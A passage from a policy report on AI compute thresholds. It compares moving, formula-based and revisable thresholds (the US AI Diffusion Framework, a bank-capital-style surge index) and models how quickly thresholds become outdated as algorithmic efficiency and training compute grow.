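The United States came close to using a moving threshold in January 2025, with the export rule called the AI Diffusion Framework and its threshold of 10^26 operations. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stressed that the rule did not restrict the publication of open models' weights, or parameters. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, meaning the best one whose parameters anyone can download. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained, the threshold would therefore rise automatically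 as open-weight models improved. If training compute is the measure of strength, the threshold is

T = max(10^26, C_open)

where C_open is the compute used to train the strongest open-weight model. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models at the time, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have started at 10^26.

This design makes sense for export controls, because there is little point in restricting a model if anyone can download a better one. Officials used similar reasoning in the 1990s when they tried to estimate the speed of the fastest computer they couldn't control, and the formula would have replaced some of that guesswork. However, *The Open Weight Paradox* calls the control largely symbolic because of its exemptions. A Chinese developer could also have loosened an American restriction by publishing a strong enough model. The formula would be a mistake in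 a safety rule, since a dangerous model doesn't become safe when somebody publishes a similar one.

The same rule left more discretion over chip exports. In its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security offered industry a three-year roadmap but declined to fix each country's chip allocation for future years, because security needs and the AI industry were changing. The Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) quotes a statute that requires export rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely" and to have "the flexibility to be adapted", two requirements that are hard to meet together.

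The moving threshold was never tested in practice, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), the Bureau would not enforce the rule while the administration completed the rescission and worked on a replacement. A formula can keep updating a threshold that officials neglect, but it can't stop a government from abolishing it.

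Both of these formulas raise the threshold as models grow. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a threshold that can fall, as part of a worldwide system for halting training runs above a compute limit. An expert panel would revise the limit regularly, adjusting it when a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best model. If the score had required 10^26 FLOP and now required 2.5 × 10^25, a proportional rule would cut the limit to a quarter of its value.

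This comes closest to tracking K(t), the compute needed for a given capability, but the panel can act only after somebody has trained and tested the more efficient model. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't settle which tests to use, and they recommend a large safety margin because tests are imprecise. Errors would also have more serious consequences than under current laws, because exceeding this limit would stop a training run instead of requiring a report.

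### Borrowing from bank capital rules

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes adjusting how much safety work companies must do as AI progress speeds up or slows down. The model is the countercyclical capital buffer, which international regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. Banks hold extra capital when lending is growing unusually fast. Regulators compare total credit, as a share of GDP, with its long-term trend. If it is g percentage points above the trend, and g is between 2 and 10, the suggested buffer is

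b = 2.5% × (g − 2)/8

of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. Below that range the suggested buffer is zero, and above it the buffer stays at 2.5 percent. National authorities don't have to follow the formula, but they have to take it into account and explain their decisions. Mehta calls this "guided discretion".

For AI, Mehta would replace the credit figure with a Capability Surge Index. It would mainly measure how fast the leading companies' total "effective compute-at-risk" is growing. For each model,

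effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry so far. When the index rose quickly, companies would have to test more, undergo more independent audits and slow their deployments. The requirements would relax when progress slowed, which Mehta thinks would help the system survive changes of government.

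The formula would miss a rise in autonomy shared by all leading models, which is the case where it matters most. A measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system, so if every leading model became twice as autonomous in the same month, A would stay at about 1 for all of them. Mehta would add results from dangerous-capability tests and benchmarks of autonomous work, which should catch such a change. C is also hard to measure, which is why Heim and Koessler advised against using effective compute in regulation.

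An index based on past growth also reacts late. If the pace of progress doubles, an index that averages the last three quarters will have risen by only a third after one quarter. Mehta therefore wants certain test results to trigger tighter requirements immediately.

Banking rules generally give banks up to a year to prepare for a higher capital buffer but let authorities cut it at once, as the Bank of England did in March 2020. This suits a credit crisis, when regulators want banks to keep lending. AI regulators would instead need to tighten requirements immediately after a sudden jump in capability. Mehta admits that AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can rescue the system after a failure, and that the indices might create false assurance.

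Guided discretion doesn't guarantee that a regulator will act either. The US Federal Reserve adopted its policy on the buffer in 2016 and then voted repeatedly over several years to leave it at zero. Those votes may have been right, since American credit was below its trend for much of that time.

### Comparison with delegated revision

The table compares these methods with the Commission's existing power to revise its threshold by delegated act.

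| Method | Speed | Predictability | Response to a sudden jump | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated revision | Three to six months after adoption, plus preparation | Developers see a draft but don't know when one will come | Possible, if the Commission starts promptly | The old threshold stays |
| Sunset clause for the whole rule | As slow as ordinary legislation | The date is known, the outcome isn't | None before the date, unless the legislature steps in | The rule ends |
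| Reviews with a deadline | Depends on the interval, and on keeping to it | High if the regulator keeps to the schedule | Waits for the next review, unless there is an emergency procedure | The old threshold stays, and a court may order a decision |
| Continuous assessment | Quick to spot a problem, but the legal steps remain | Low | Good, if the body has the staff and data | The old threshold stays |
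| Formula | Almost immediate | The method is known, future values aren't | Good only for the quantity in the formula | The threshold still moves |
| Surge index with guided discretion | Weeks to several quarters | Moderate | Good, if test results can trigger action | Requirements mostly stay as they are |

Of these mechanisms, only a sunset clause for the whole rule is clearly worse than delegated revision at keeping a compute threshold current. It is as slow as ordinary legislation and can end oversight by accident. It makes more sense as a check on government power. Mehta recommends one so that a government that misused companies' safety reports would have to ask the legislature to renew its authority.

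Automatic formulas work better than expiry dates or scheduled reviews when nobody acts, but a formula that doesn't match the threshold's purpose can move the threshold in the wrong direction. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to be able to replace compute with a better measure, which a formula can't do.

Delegated revision would probably work better with a deadline and a fallback. The law could require the Commission to confirm or change the threshold by a set date each year and publish its reasons. If the Commission missed the date, a formula in the law would set the threshold until it decided. Missing a deadline would then have an immediate effect, whereas the EPA could miss one for years until somebody sued. To catch sudden jumps in ability, the law could also require tests for dangerous abilities in models below the threshold, and an extra review whenever one of them matched the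 models above the threshold.

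## Calculation: how long a threshold stays useful when revision takes time

A yearly deadline for revising a threshold helps only if each figure stays accurate enough for about a year. Whether it does depends on how fast AI changes and how long the law takes to respond. The simple model below combines these two factors and is this report's own.

### The drift formula

The model uses four quantities:

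- g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, so K, the compute needed for a given capability, falls by a factor of g each year.
- k is the yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs.
- T is the number of years between reviews.
- L is the revision lag, here the number of years from a review until the new figure applies.

Suppose a regulator reviews a threshold on 1 January and the new figure applies from 1 October. The next review is on 1 July, and its figure applies from the following 1 April. On 31 March, just before that change, the threshold still reflects conditions 15 months earlier, which is T + L. By then, a threshold meant to mark a level of capability is too high by a factor of

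g^(T+L)

and one meant to mark the leading models is too low by a factor of

k^(T+L)

The table uses g = 3 and k = 4.5, which are close to the estimates based on data up to 2023 or 2024.

| Schedule | T + L in years | Capability threshold too high by | Leading-model threshold too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-yearly review, three-month lag | 0.75 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Half-yearly review, nine-month lag | 1.25 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
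| Yearly review, one-year lag | 2 | 9 | 20 |
| Yearly review, two-year lag | 3 | 27 | 91 |

A nine-month lag is realistic for the European Commission if it prepares quickly. California could manage a one-year lag if its legislature acted on each yearly recommendation immediately. A US federal agency might well need two years. Just before each revision, its threshold would then be as outdated as one left unchanged for three years, as the EU's has been.

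The formula also gives the time until the error reaches a chosen size m:

T + L = ln m / ln g

For a threshold meant to mark the leading models, k replaces g. A capability threshold becomes wrong by a factor of ten after about 2.1 years, and a leading-model threshold after about 1.5 years.

Because the review interval T and the lag L are added together, cutting six months from the lag helps as much as replacing half-yearly reviews with continuous assessment. A legislature that orders more frequent reviews but leaves a two-year revision procedure in place will gain little.

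Erben and colleagues advise that a threshold reviewed every six months should allow for a doubling of compute, given growth of four- to fivefold a year. With T = 0.5 and no lag, the model gives 4^0.5 = 2 and 5^0.5 = 2.2, which agrees with their rule. But the rule covers only the time between reviews. If there is a nine-month lag in addition, the threshold would have to allow for compute to grow by a factor of 5.7 to 7.5.

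### Newer estimates of the rates

Most recent estimates of g are above 3. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines the trends at different levels of capability, which have a weighted mean of 60-fold a year and a median of 16-fold. Its author expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an interval of 2 to 200.

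Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives k as fivefold a year since 2020. It also reports that computing performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, the relevant rate for a threshold meant to catch big spenders.

| Quantity | Source | Yearly factor | Error after 15 months | Time to a tenfold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Tadepalli | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 years |
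| Algorithmic efficiency | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 9.4 | 1.3 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Epoch AI | 10 | 18 | 1 year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | MIRI | 20 | 42 | 9 months |
| Frontier training compute | Epoch AI | 5 | 7.5 | 1.4 years |
| Computing performance per dollar | Epoch AI | 1.49 | 1.6 | 5.8 years |

The uncertainty about g matters more than the choice of schedule. Across Ho's interval, the error after 15 months ranges from 2.4 to 133. The highest estimates come from fitting lines through a few models, a method that Ho notes sometimes produces absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. The lowest estimate in the table, from Tadepalli, has a different weakness. It relies mainly on the compute needed to run models, not to train them.

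Distillation is one reason to expect K to fall faster than in the middle estimates. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. The sixfold estimate excludes distilled models, but a regulator trying to catch every model with a dangerous capability would have to include them.

The growth of frontier compute could slow down. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and will reach about nine months by around 2027, after which longer runs would make little economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer and developers did nothing to compensate, k would fall from 5 to about 3.6. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that the leading companies have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips,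 which they can't do indefinitely.

Growth may have slowed already. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about ten times the largest run known when the EU chose its threshold in December 2023, far less than the 91-fold growth that k = 4.5 implies over three years. Companies may have trained larger, undisclosed models, but a regulator who had raised the threshold 91-fold to match that trend would have set it above every run Epoch AI has identified.

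### What the model assumes

The model needs a limit on how much K or frontier compute changes during T + L, but not a steady rate of change or a scaling law with fixed constants.

A revisable threshold still needs compute to rank models of the same period roughly correctly by capability, and this ranking has exceptions. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. This gap is better read as a difference between two companies than as a trend, which would imply a 244-million-fold (5^12) efficiency gain per year. A threshold that suited xAI would have been about five times too high for OpenAI from the day the regulator set it.

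Such differences use up part of the error that a rule can tolerate, as do mistakes in measuring K. If d is the combined factor, the total error just before a revision is

d × g^(T+L)

With d = 2 and g = 3, the error reaches a factor of ten after about 1.5 years instead of 2.1. With d = 5, it takes less than eight months.

The formula also uses one value of g for all model sizes, although past efficiency gains seem to have been larger for bigger training runs.

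### A sudden jump

Now suppose that a new training method cuts the compute needed for a capability by a factor of J within a few weeks. The error just before the next revision becomes

J × g^(T+L)

Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some mathematics and science benchmarks, and cites estimates of 5- to 30-fold for single improvements made after pre-training. With J = 10, g = 3 and the 15-month schedule, the threshold ends up 39 times too high.

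More frequent reviews do little about this, because even continuous assessment would save six months at most. The outdated threshold stays in force for 15 months if the jump comes just after a review, and for nine months even if it comes just before one, because the new figure has to go through the same procedure.

The regulator could set the threshold low enough to withstand a jump, but the margin would have to be very large. If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, the threshold would have to be about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute needed to train a model that fits on a consumer graphics card.

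Jumps disrupt a leading-model threshold less, because the ranking of models changes little once every company adopts the new method. If one company keeps the method secret, its best model falls below the threshold only if the method saves more compute than the gap between the threshold and the compute used by rival models. Drift widens that gap, since the largest training runs keep growing while the threshold stays fixed. A leading-model threshold that isn't revised therefore covers too many models, but an unusually efficient model is also less likely to fall below it.

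### A rate that is itself rising

The jump happens once, but the rate of improvement can also increase. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which implies a larger speed-up in methods. Cotra uses a factor of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of that speed-up comes from AI.

This factor multiplies the exponent, so a threefold yearly gain becomes 3^2 = 9 if methods improve twice as fast and 3^3 = 27 if they improve three times as fast. On the 15-month schedule, the capability threshold ends up 16 to 62 times too high, instead of 3.9 times. At 27-fold a year, the error reaches tenfold after 8.4 months, before a figure with a nine-month lag takes effect.

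If the speed-up continues, old figures quickly become useless. Suppose methods now improve threefold a year, but the exponent doubles every year. After 15 months the error is a factor of 8.9, which some rules could tolerate. After three years it is about 66,000, compared with 27 at a constant rate.

Nobody knows whether the speed-up will continue. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect AI to speed up researchers more and more. Tadepalli finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of simulations, but cautions that this is not the probability that it will happen. Ho leans against it because he expects a shortage of compute to slow research. The evidence of acceleration is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found none on WeirdML V2, a coding test in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind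 of work, so progress on the other measures may partly reflect what companies chose to train for.

### Setting the threshold ahead of the trend

A regulator that expects drift can allow for it in advance. At the January review, it could set the threshold at the current K divided by 3.9, the level it expects K to reach by the end of the following March. If g is 3, the threshold is never too high, and on its first day it is only 1.7 times too low. If g turns out to be 10, the threshold ends up 4.5 times too high, compared with 18 times without the allowance.

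Setting a threshold for leading models ahead of the trend is riskier because it means raising the threshold. If a regulator raises it 6.6-fold and the largest runs then stop growing, it will be 6.6 times too high and may miss some of the leading models. The recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 also relied on the largest runs continuing to grow.

Regulators should therefore use a fairly high estimate of g when they lower a threshold in advance and a low estimate of k when they raise one. If the forecast is wrong, the threshold will then tend to cover too many models rather than miss dangerous ones. Better measurement would reduce the margin regulators need, and Erben and colleagues ask whether enforcement authorities could fund their own experiments on efficiency.

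### Emergency powers and designation

Unlike forecasts, an emergency power could help with a jump that nobody expects. If testers noticed the jump within two months and the regulator could apply a new figure one month later, the outdated threshold would stay in force for three months instead of 9 to 15. The power would be much less useful against a rate that keeps rising. At 27-fold a year, a threshold becomes three times too high in four months, so the regulator would have to declare an emergency every few months.

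Case-by-case designation works best just after a jump, while only one or two companies have the new method. Other companies took months to copy OpenAI's o1, and during that time a regulator could have examined o1-mini individually without changing the threshold for everyone. Once dozens of developers use the method, designating their models one at a time takes too much work, so the threshold has to change.

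### When a revisable threshold is enough

A revisable proxy is sufficient if the drift over T + L, together with any jump and the differences between developers, stays within the error that the rule's purpose can tolerate. For a capability threshold, the condition is

d × J × g^(T+L) ≤ m

where m is the tolerated error. The table shows the highest g that meets it when there is no jump and developers are equally efficient.

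| Tolerated error m | T + L = 0.75 years | T + L = 1.25 years | T + L = 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 21.5 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 137 | 19 | 3.4 |

With a tolerance of 10, half-yearly reviews and a nine-month lag are enough if K falls threefold or sixfold a year. They are not enough if K falls tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, but either switching to continuous assessment or shortening the lag to three months would be enough. If K falls 27-fold a year, neither change is enough on its own.

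A legislature can increase m by setting the threshold well below K. This is easy to justify when crossing the threshold only means filing a report, but much harder if the rule stops training runs. A legislature that would accept an error of only a factor of 1.5 would need a new figure every four and a half months at g = 3, even if revision took no time. A strict ban based on compute would therefore need a relation between compute and capability that hardly changes from year to year.

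For a leading-model threshold, the tolerance is better measured by the number of models covered than by operations. Epoch AI forecast that the number of models above 10^26 operations would triple during 2026 and then almost double each year until 2030, though the forecast has so far proved too high. At those rates, with half-yearly reviews and a nine-month lag, a threshold that covers 15 models at the time of one review would cover between 33 and 59 just before the figure from the next review took effect. An agency that can examine 60 models could manage with that schedule, but one that can examine only 20 would need faster revisions, more staff or permission to choose which models to examine.
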